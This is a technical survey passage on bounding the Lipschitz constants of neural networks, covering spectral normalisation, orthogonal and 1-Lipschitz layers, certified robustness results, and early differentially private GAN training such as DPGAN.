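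In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned functions that were far too simple. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. At each training step, they picked random points on the lines between real and generated images, computed the critic's input gradient g at those points, and added 10(‖g‖ − 1)² to the loss. This encourages a slope of 1 at the sampled points, but the critic can be much steeper elsewhere. The sampled region also moves as the generator changes, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz bound.

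### Acting on the weight matrices

A penalty can also apply directly to the weight matrices, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added (λ/2)σ(W)² to the loss for each weight matrix W, where σ(W) is its spectral norm. They wanted classifiers to be more accurate on new images, especially after training with large batches. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network trained with batches of 4,096 reached 69.7% accuracy with the penalty and 63.9% without any penalty.

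This penalty covers all inputs, since the norm of a matrix doesn't depend on the data, but it doesn't cap the norm. Suppose raising a layer's norm by 1 lowers the rest of the loss by 0.05. With their λ of 0.01, training then settles at a norm of 5, where the penalty's slope, 0.01σ, equals 0.05.

*Parseval Networks* (2017), by Cisse and colleagues, describes an early form of the orthogonal layer. Small corrections during training push the rows of each matrix towards being perpendicular and of length 1, so the matrix norms end up close to 1 but are not guaranteed to stay below it.

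Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, imposed a hard limit by projection. After each training step, they replaced W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

The projection leaves a weight matrix unchanged if its norm is below the limit λ, and otherwise scales it down until its norm equals λ. A chain of d such layers, with 1-Lipschitz functions between them, has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ. In experiments on CIFAR-100, adding the projection to a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through a layer, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 70.2%.

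The guarantee depends on computing ‖W‖ correctly. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, ‖W‖ is the largest such sum in any column. Computing either norm takes one pass through the matrix. The spectral norm, used for Euclidean distance, takes more computation, and Gouk and colleagues only estimated it.

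### Spectral normalisation step by step

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) made the division by the norm part of the network. Each layer stores an unrestricted matrix W, but the network computes with W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. This scales every matrix to norm 1, including those already below the limit, which projection would leave unchanged. Both methods guarantee the limit if the norms are computed exactly.

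Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running guess of the direction that matters. For each layer, it starts with a random vector u and then repeats these steps during training:

1. Set v to Wᵀu and divide it by its length.
2. Set u to Wv and divide it by its length.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as s = uᵀWv.
4. Run the network on a batch with W/s in place of W, and compute the loss.
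5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to W, taking the division by s into account, and update W.
6. Keep u as the starting point for the next training step.

Steps 1 and 2 are one round of power iteration. The starting vector is a weighted sum of W's singular vectors. Multiplying by W and its transpose scales each term by the square of its singular value, so repeated rounds turn the vector towards the direction with the largest singular value. One round per training step is usually enough for a good estimate, because W changes little between steps and each step starts from the previous step's u.

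In step 5, the derivative of s with respect to W is the matrix uvᵀ. If G is the gradient with respect to the normalised matrix W/s, the gradient with respect to W is (G − c·uvᵀ)/s, where c is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of G and W/s. The correction removes the gradient's component along W, because making W bigger cannot lower the loss when the division by s cancels the change.

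Miyato and colleagues compared GANs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using inception score, a measure of image quality and variety. With the same type of network, spectral normalisation scored 7.42, the gradient penalty 6.68 and weight clipping 6.41. Spectral normalisation also took less computation than the gradient penalty, which needs an extra forward and backward pass through the critic.

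### An estimate that is never too high

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W by applying W to a vector and measuring how much the vector's length grows. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. As Gouk and colleagues pointed out, the estimate is therefore too low until the iteration has converged, and dividing W by it gives a matrix with a norm above 1.

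The matrix W = diag(2, 1) has spectral norm 2. In the version of power iteration that Gouk and colleagues used, one round multiplies the starting vector (1, 1)/√2 by WᵀW, giving (4, 1)/√2. Applying W to this vector increases its length by a factor of √65/√17, or about 1.955. Dividing W by 1.955 leaves a matrix of norm 1.023. Fifty layers with this error have a product bound of about 3.1 instead of 1.

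The algorithm of Miyato and colleagues does one fewer multiplication before estimating the norm. From the same starting vector, its estimate is 1.844, so the normalised matrix has norm 1.085 and the bound for fifty layers is about 58. Because the algorithm keeps u between steps, its next estimate would be 1.988 if W did not change, and the bound for fifty layers would fall to 1.34.

The excess can also be real rather than an artefact of the product bound. If all fifty layers use the same matrix, they all stretch the first coordinate. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so for positive inputs the network multiplies changes in that coordinate by 3.1.

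This is harmless in a GAN, where the critic needs some limit on its slope to give the generator useful gradients, and a limit of 3.1 works about as well as 1. When Miyato and colleagues checked the seven convolutional layers of one critic, the norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, with larger errors in two layers early in training. Seven layers at 1.05 would give a product of about 1.4, which would make no noticeable difference to GAN training.

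The same error is serious in a privacy proof. Suppose someone assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the fifty-layer network, adds Gaussian noise for ε = 0.3, and publishes the output. If the constant is really 3.1, the sensitivity can be 3.1 times as large as assumed, and by the classical formula the same noise guarantees only ε = 0.93. The published guarantee would be false, just as it was when an untrusted client misstated a program's Lipschitz constant to Jha and Raskhodnikova's server, and nothing in the network's behaviour would reveal the mistake.

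Power iteration can also get stuck. If it starts from (0, 1), it estimates the norm of diag(2, 1) as 1 at every step. A random start makes this practically impossible at first, but Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, noticed that it can happen later in training, in layers that scale each coordinate separately. If the vector has settled on (1, 0) for diag(2, 1) and training then changes the matrix to diag(2, 3), the estimate stays at 2 although the norm is now 3. Tsuzuku et al. added a little random noise to the vector at each step to prevent this.

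### What a safe bound needs

A privacy proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on the spectral norm. For a matrix of moderate size, a full singular value decomposition provides one if a small margin is added for rounding errors. Some formulas that need little computation also give upper bounds. One is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 2.24 for diag(2, 1). Another takes absolute values of the entries, multiplies the largest row sum by the largest column sum, and takes the square root of the product. For diag(2, 1), this gives the exact norm, 2. For large matrices, either bound can be far above the true norm.

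Tsuzuku and colleagues used a theorem that turns power iteration into an upper bound. Let Rₖ be the estimate of the squared norm after k rounds, and let Δₖ be n(Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Then, with a certain probability over the random start, the squared norm is at most

Rₖ + (Δₖ + √(Δₖ(4Rₖ + Δₖ)))/2.

If the estimate is still rising, Δₖ is large and the formula adds a wide margin. For diag(2, 1) and the starting vector (1, 1)/√2, the formula bounds the norm by 2.79 after two rounds and by 2.06 after four.

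For a single random start, the theorem guarantees a success probability of only about 20%. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore suggest running 128 starts and taking the largest bound, which fails with probability below 10⁻¹². A privacy proof could add this failure probability to δ, but would have to do so for every bound used. If each of 50 layers needs a new bound at each of 10,000 training steps, the 500,000 bounds could add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ to δ. That is small compared with a δ of 10⁻⁵ but thousands of times larger than VaultGemma's δ.

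Dividing a weight matrix by a safe upper bound on its norm can weaken the signal in a deep network. For example, dividing diag(2, 1) by 2.06 leaves a norm of about 0.97, and fifty such layers shrink even the best-preserved signal to 23% of its original size.

### Convolutions

Most of these networks processed images with convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but the matrix is much larger than the kernel. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 input channels and 64 output channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, while a 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights.

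Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, rearranged the kernel into a small matrix, 64 × 576 in this example, and used its spectral norm. This matrix describes how one patch of the image affects the output at one position. But patches overlap, so one pixel affects the output at several positions, which the matrix does not account for.

A 3 × 3 kernel with one channel and every weight equal to 1/3 has norm 1 when rearranged as a row of nine numbers, so spectral normalisation leaves it unchanged. But if every pixel of an image rises by 1, every output away from the edges rises by 9 × 1/3 = 3. On a 32 × 32 image with zeros around the border, the convolution's true norm is about 2.98. Seven such layers could have a Lipschitz constant of about 2,100 while the algorithm's estimate is 1. In contrast, a kernel with 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere copies the image, so its norm as a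 row and its true norm are both 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that if no input pixel contributes to more than n output positions, the norm of the convolution is at least the norm of the rearranged kernel and at most √n times as large. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, √n is 3. Dividing the kernel by three times the rearranged norm therefore guarantees a norm of at most 1, but it would shrink the output of the copying kernel to a third at every layer.

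A more accurate approach is to run power iteration on the convolution itself. Gouk and colleagues observed that multiplying by the convolution's matrix is the same as applying the layer, and multiplying by its transpose is the same as passing a vector backwards through the layer, which training software already does. Scaman and Virmaux used automatic differentiation to compute both steps together, since the gradient of ½‖Wx‖² is WᵀWx. The method accounts for the borders and for kernels that skip pixels, but it underestimates the spectral norm until it converges.

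*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) uses the Fourier transform to compute every singular value of a convolutional layer exactly, in two lines of code. The method assumes that the image wraps around, so that its left edge meets its right edge and its top meets its bottom. The transform splits the layer's matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest singular value among these is the layer's norm. In the example with 64 channels, there are 1,024 such matrices, each of size 64 × 64.

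Convolutional layers usually surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) points out that the result is only an approximation for them. It becomes an upper bound on the layer's norm if the calculation first adds a border of zeros at least as wide as the kernel. Wrapping then cannot bring in pixels from the opposite edge, so the zero-padded layer computes part of what the wrapped layer computes and its norm cannot be larger.

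According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), there is no known practical way to compute all the singular values of kernels that skip pixels, and its software uses power iteration to compute the largest. *Fantastic Four* (2019) gives an upper bound on the largest singular value that takes less computation and does not depend on the size of the image. The method rearranges the kernel into a matrix in four ways and multiplies the smallest of the four norms by the square root of the kernel's area.

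### The other layers

Normalising every weight matrix does not bound a network's Lipschitz constant if the layers between the matrices can stretch distances. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies differences in that channel by 10 and undoes the constraint on the preceding matrix. Gouk and colleagues therefore limited the scale of these layers too. Tsuzuku and colleagues included the layers in their bound and argued that ignoring them had weakened earlier methods.

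Many networks also contain residual blocks, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, so the bound doubles with each block and reaches about 10¹⁵ after fifty. Averaging x and g(x) instead of adding them keeps the bound at 1.

Some published constants for the simpler layers are wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected two from the 2018 papers, which gave 1 for both the sigmoid function and softmax. The correct constants are 1/4 for sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, so these errors only made the bounds looser. Constants that are too small are more dangerous because they can make the bounds invalid. Several of the early papers treat max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, as 1-Lipschitz, which is true if the windows do not overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed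 two pixels apart, one pixel can be the largest value in four windows at once, and the constant is √4 = 2.

### Certified robustness

For classifiers, the main attraction of a Lipschitz bound was that it could prove an answer safe from small changes to the image. Suppose a network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Its margin M is the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score among the others. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, if the network has Lipschitz constant at most L, no change to the image shorter than

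M / (√2 L)

can alter the answer.

A change of length r in the input moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. The worst case is an attack that puts all of this movement into two scores, lowering the correct one and raising its rival by the same amount. Each score then moves by Lr/√2, so the gap between them shrinks by √2 Lr. The answer can change only if √2 Lr is at least M.

If a network gives three classes scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, the margin is 3. With L = 1, no change to the input shorter than about 2.1 can change the predicted class. With the bound of 790,000 for AlexNet, the same margin would certify a radius of less than 0.000003. The smallest change to a single pixel that an ordinary image file can record, 1/255 of the pixel's range, is more than a thousand times larger than that radius.

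To get useful certificates, Tsuzuku and colleagues included the Lipschitz bound L in training. They chose a radius c and added √2cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The loss could then be low only if the correct class's score exceeded every other class's original score by more than that amount, so training had to widen this margin or reduce L.

On a small image classifier, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. A standard attack on the ordinary version of the network succeeded with changes of median length 0.97, so the new guarantee covered changes about as large as those that had caused errors before. The bound also became tighter, falling from an estimated 40 times the true constant in the ordinary network to about 1.4 times in the one trained for certification. Scaman and Virmaux measured large gaps in networks trained without regard to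 the bound, so similar gaps need not appear in networks trained to keep it small.

The method did less well on a larger network. For a 16-layer residual network that read house numbers from street photographs, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Under an attack with changes of length 0.5, accuracy was 55%, compared with 21% for ordinary training, but the median certified radius was only about 0.03. Stricter training and different pooling raised the radius above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) notes that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, and traces part of the problem to the theoretical and practical limits of the simple layer-by-layer calculation of the constant.

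## Orthogonal layers and tighter bounds

Keeping every layer's spectral norm at 1 guarantees that a network is 1-Lipschitz, but the network's actual slope can be far below 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced part of this gap to ReLU. A ReLU network whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot represent some simple 1-Lipschitz functions, including the absolute value.

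### The absolute value

The natural way to build |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x) using the column matrix (1, −1), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs using the row matrix (1, 1). Each matrix has spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 reduces their norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has a slope of magnitude 1/2 even though the norms only guarantee a bound of 1.

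Anil and colleagues studied networks in which every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation is 1-Lipschitz, nondecreasing and applied to each coordinate separately. They proved that such a network is linear if its input gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU network is nonlinear only if some unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others. When inactive, that unit blocks its share of the gradient, and matrices with norm at most 1 cannot make up the loss.

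Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into the larger value followed by the smaller. The absolute value then takes three steps:

1. Multiply x by the column (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. Multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2, which gives (|x| + |x|)/2 = |x|.

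Both matrices have norm 1, so the bound equals the true Lipschitz constant.

The same problem arises when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. A matrix's norm is then its largest row sum of absolute values, so the column (1, −1) has norm 1 but the row (1, 1) has norm 2. ReLU networks with a norm product of 1 cannot approximate |x| arbitrarily well on [−1, 1]. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) points out that sorting (x, −x) and keeping the larger entry gives |x| exactly with the same norm product.

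### Keeping the length of gradients

Sorting only rearranges numbers, so a gradient passing back through it keeps its length. A weight matrix can still shorten the gradient, even after spectral normalisation, which controls only the largest singular value. For example, diag(1, 0.1) has norm 1 but shrinks a gradient along the second coordinate to a tenth of its length.

A gradient-norm-preserving network is a 1-Lipschitz network whose layers preserve the length of gradients passed back through them. It usually combines sorting with orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. If a layer changes the number of coordinates, its matrix can have perpendicular unit-length rows or columns, but not both. A layer that adds coordinates can still shrink some gradients. In the absolute-value network, the first layer passes back the gradient (1, −1)/√2 at full length but would reduce (1, 1)/√2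 to zero.

The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound on a network's slope when the layers shorten the gradient as it passes back through them. Suppose every layer of a ten-layer network has norm 1, but each passes back at most 90% of the gradient's length at the inputs and in the directions that occur. The network's slope is then at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the product of the norms is 1. Setting the privacy noise by the product would add almost three times as much noise as necessary.

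Anil and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with orthogonal weights and an overall Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The largest slope they observed was close to 8 for the ReLU network and closer to 10 for the GroupSort network. The ReLU network also behaved more like a linear function than an unconstrained network did. Under the tightest limits, about 10% of its units were positive on all the training data, so ReLU had no effect on them.

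Another experiment separated the effects of sorting and orthogonality by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real digits and digits from a GAN. A 1-Lipschitz critic cannot overestimate this distance, so higher estimates are better. With ReLU and spectral normalisation, the estimate was 0.95. Sorting in pairs alone raised it to 1.36, orthogonal weights alone to 1.40, and both together to 2.16.

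### Which functions the networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also proved a universal approximation theorem. It covers every 1-Lipschitz function with a single number as output, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, with distance measured in a p-norm (p = 2 is Euclidean distance). For any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function at every input. The network is fully connected, sorts in pairs, and satisfies two conditions:

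- The first matrix has norm 1 from the p-norm to the largest-coordinate norm. For p = 2, this means that its longest row has length 1.
- In every later matrix, the largest row sum of absolute values is 1.

The theorem sets no limit on the network's width or depth.

The proof first shows that, for any two inputs and any pair of values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some permitted network takes those values. It then shows that the maximum and the minimum of two permitted networks are also permitted, because a larger network can run both side by side and sort their outputs. Combining enough of these networks through maxima and minima can approximate the target everywhere.

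This argument fails when every matrix is limited in spectral norm, as in most networks that people train, because stacking two matrices of norm 1 that act on the same input can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues found no function that such sorting networks failed to approximate in practice, but left the theoretical question open.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved universality in Euclidean distance for a different design, which uses ReLU. Each residual layer computes

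x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

An ordinary residual block can have Lipschitz constant 2, but this layer's constant stays at or below 1 because it uses the same matrix twice, with a minus sign. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. ReLU with a skip connection can therefore compute the absolute value exactly. Murari and colleagues' first theorem leaves the norm of an initial matrix unrestricted, which makes it hard to limit the network's overall Lipschitz constant in training. Their second design limits the norm of every matrix and needs only a fixed width.

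González-Sanz and colleagues worked out how many weights a network that sorts in pairs needs to reach a given accuracy. If the target function has q inputs and α bounded derivatives, with α at least 1, an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−q/α) weights. With four inputs, halving the error takes about 16 times as many weights for α = 1 and four times as many for α = 2. The Lipschitz bound stays fixed as the network grows, although it may be larger than the target's Lipschitz constant.

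### Making a matrix orthogonal

The method that Anil and colleagues used, Björck iteration, repeatedly replaces W with

W(3I − WᵀW)/2,

where I is the identity matrix. This changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four rounds. The starting matrix must not be too large, because a singular value of 3 would become −9 and keep growing. Software therefore first divides W by an estimate of its spectral norm.

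Power iteration underestimates the norm, so this division can leave a norm above 1. Björck iteration corrects the error, because s(3 − s²)/2 never exceeds 1 when s is between 0 and √3. In the earlier spectral normalisation example, one round of power iteration left diag(2, 1) with norm 1.085, and one Björck round would reduce it to 0.989. Apart from rounding errors, a single round brings the norm to 1 or below whenever the estimate is at least 58% of the true norm. Stopping the iteration early then loses some gradient length but keeps the Lipschitz guarantee.

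Each round takes two matrix multiplications. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds per training step and 15 or more at the end, since 15 at every step would take too long for wide layers. After training, the software can store the finished matrix so that the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The Cayley transform needs no iteration. It takes an unrestricted square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and computes

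W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The result is orthogonal for every θ, but each update requires a matrix inverse. Luo and colleagues also note that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out all mirror reflections. In two dimensions, for example, A has entries t and −t off the diagonal, and W is a rotation by twice the arctangent of t. Setting t = 1 gives a quarter turn, but no finite t gives a half turn.

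### Orthogonal convolutions

Convolutions are harder because neighbouring patches overlap, so orthogonalising the rearranged kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, describes several solutions.

Block convolutions (BCOP) build one kernel from small orthogonal steps. Some steps mix the channels at each pixel, and others move part of the signal to a neighbouring pixel. Every step preserves the signal's length, so their composition does too. A 3 × 3 kernel requires five small matrices, which the software orthogonalises by Björck iteration.

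Skew orthogonal convolutions use the exponential series

I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which gives an orthogonal result when A = θ − θᵀ. Here A is itself a convolution, and its powers apply it repeatedly. The software has to stop after a few terms, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. The original version computes the series afresh for every input, even after training.

For images that wrap around at the edges, the software can instead apply the Cayley transform to each of the convolution's per-frequency matrices. Every such layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, which slows the network both during and after training.

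Newer software needs less computation. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a library whose default convolution extends the block method and produces an ordinary kernel. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it takes at most 13% longer than an unconstrained convolution. The library's version of skew orthogonal convolutions computes the kernel once per weight update instead of once per input, and needs three or four terms instead of the original's six.

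The library's tests also exposed a mistake in a published activation function. A missing factor of 1/√2 made its Lipschitz constant √2 instead of 1. Ten of these activations could raise a network's constant to 32, while the theoretical value was still 1.

### 1-Lipschitz layers without orthogonality

Some later layers give up exact orthogonality in return for simpler computation. The almost-orthogonal layer, or AOL, uses

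W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the layer divides the columns of θ by √2 and √3. The resulting singular values are 1 and about 0.41. The norm is never above 1, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication and no estimate of a spectral norm. But this layer can shrink a gradient to 41% of its length. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, training tends to make these layers nearly orthogonal anyway.

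The convex potential layer, or CPL, is the residual layer of Murari and colleagues with τ at its largest permitted value:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b).

This layer multiplies by θ and then by θᵀ, so it takes about twice as much computation as a layer with one matrix of the same size, both during and after training. It also requires an estimate of the spectral norm of θ. If the true norm is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the layer computes x − 2.47x for positive x (with θ = 1 and b = 0), a slope of about −1.47. An estimate 10% too low thus raises the Lipschitz constant by 47%, compared with 11% in ordinary spectral normalisation. A related layer, SLL, avoids this problem by scaling with AOL's matrix D instead of the spectral norm.

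### Does the constraint reduce accuracy?

Networks with these constraints have generally been less accurate than ordinary ones, and many researchers concluded that they were not expressive enough. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) disputed this for classification in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number leaves its answers unchanged. If an ordinary classifier has Lipschitz constant 1,000, dividing its scores by 1,000 gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that is equally accurate and equally hard to attack.

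The same argument applies to ReLU networks with a norm limit on every layer. Dividing each matrix by its norm, and rescaling the biases to match, only rescales the output. For example, |x|/2 − 1/2 gives scores half as large as |x| − 1 does, but separates the numbers with |x| above 1 from the rest equally well. Being unable to represent |x| therefore limits the size of a classifier's scores without limiting which answers it can give.

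Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy, which it could do only by memorising the labels.

They attributed much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss function. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss for a score f is log(1 + e^(−τyf)), where τ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, and a 1-Lipschitz network gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Both answers are right, but with τ = 1 each image still has a loss of 0.47. Training can then lower the total loss by improving the scores of easy images while worsening those of hard ones. With τ = 20, the same scores give a loss of only 0.00005. An ordinary network can get the same effect by increasing its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

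A higher τ therefore favours accuracy over wide margins. As τ approaches zero, the best network approaches the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, which has the widest average margin but can misclassify almost half the data. After tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

That is still below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks commonly reach. The rescaling argument proves that an accurate 1-Lipschitz classifier exists, but training may not find it, and its margins may be tiny. Dividing AlexNet's scores by its bound of 790,000, for example, would leave margins so small that noise calibrated to a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overwhelm them. Private predictions depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the limits on what these networks can represent still matter.

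### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change to the image up to a given radius. The most common radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, measured in Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses orthogonal convolutions computed through the Fourier transform. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported better results with LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The table lists percentages for the version of each network that did best at this radius. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

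| Dataset | Generated images | BRONet, clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
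| ImageNet | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, much of the improvement came from size. A LipNeXt network with 64 million weights reached 81.5% clean and 71.2% certified accuracy, almost the same as BRONet with 68 million. The version in the first row has 256 million weights. At the larger radius of 108/255, this bigger network had lower certified accuracy than the smaller LipNeXt, 43.3% instead of 45.9%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images and 512 million weights, certified accuracy at that radius rose to 55.8%.

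These results also show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An AOL network from 2022 certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 without generated data, more than LipNeXt did, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

The largest LipNeXt network trained on ImageNet has 2 billion weights. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is well below the 76% of ResNet-50, a standard unconstrained network with about 26 million weights. A separately trained LipNeXt of the same size certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1 and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

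Two design choices made this size practical. The first was to replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with wrapped edges, preserves every distance only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and multiplies by the matrix's transpose. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels, which preserves gradient lengths, as sorting does.

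The second was to update the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which the software approximates with the first few terms of the exponential series. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The 2-billion-weight network took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet, adjusted to a machine with eight H100 chips, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million weights.

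Because of the approximation, the matrices do not stay exactly orthogonal during training. For a rotation by a small angle t, stopping the series after A²/2 gives a norm of √(1 + t⁴/4), slightly above 1. In the steps where Hu and colleagues stop there, the excess is below one part in a million, but it can accumulate. Once per pass through the data, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. They also train with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

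A robustness certificate depends only on the final weights, so the software can orthogonalise the matrices precisely after training and compute the certificate at higher numerical precision. But private training that derives its noise from the layer norms needs a valid bound at every step.

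## Early private training that used bounds on the network

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tried to limit a record's effect on training through the design of the network, not through gradient clipping alone. Some worked on GANs, because a Wasserstein GAN already constrains its critic. A hospital, for example, could train a GAN on patient records and publish the generator, which anyone could then use to produce artificial records.

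### A gradient bound from clipped weights

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2018) kept the weight clipping of the original Wasserstein GAN and used it to bound the critic's parameter gradients. Its method, DPGAN, pairs each real record in a batch with a generated one and computes the gradient of the difference between their scores. It sums these gradients, adds normal noise with standard deviation σc to each coordinate, and divides by the batch size. After each update, it clips every weight to [−p, p]. Only the critic's training uses real records, so the generator's training just post-processes the critic's noisy updates.

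DPGAN never clips a gradient, so its privacy depends on c, a limit on the length of the gradient for one pair. Xie and colleagues assume that every record has bounded length, that no activation outputs more than B, and that no activation has a slope above B′. They then derive c in four steps:

1. The gradient for the weight between two units is aδ, where a is the lower unit's output and δ is the derivative of the critic's score with respect to the upper unit's input. By assumption, a is at most B.
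2. Passing δ back through a layer of m units adds up m terms, each multiplied by a weight of at most p and a slope of at most B′. The limit on δ therefore grows by a factor of at most mpB′.
3. If mpB′ is at most 1, the limit does not grow with depth. Xie and colleagues conclude that no entry of the gradient exceeds pBB′².
4. Adding up all the entries, and doubling the result to cover the generated record, gives c = 2pBB′² Σ mₖmₖ₊₁, where mₖ is the number of units in layer k.

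ReLU's output has no fixed bound B, but Xie and colleagues point out that bounded inputs and weights still limit every unit's output. The derivation does not use the critic's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. Weight clipping limits that constant too, but the noise depends on the gradient with respect to the parameters.

### Problems with the bound

The condition in step 3 allows only narrow layers. In the MNIST experiments, p was 0.01 and the slope was at most 1, so a layer could have at most 100 units. With 500 units, the limit on δ would grow fivefold at every layer. For hospital records with 1,071 entries each, Xie and colleagues set p to 0.1, which would allow at most 10 units per layer.

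The formula is also wrong for the output layer. No weights lie above that layer, so the factor p does not belong there. For a critic with 784 pixel inputs between 0 and 1, 100 hidden tanh units and one linear output, the formula gives c = 2 when p = 0.01. If every first-layer weight is 0.01 and every output weight is 0, a white image brings each hidden unit almost to 1, while a black image leaves it at 0. If the white image is real and the black one generated, the gradient for the 100 output weights is almost exactly (1, …, 1), which has length 10, so the noise would be five times too small.

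In deeper critics, DPGAN's formula can give far too large a bound, because it adds up entries instead of computing a Euclidean length. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units raises c to 202. Multiplying the largest possible lengths of a and δ at each layer gives a valid bound of about 21, ignoring biases, so a usable bound was available for a small critic.

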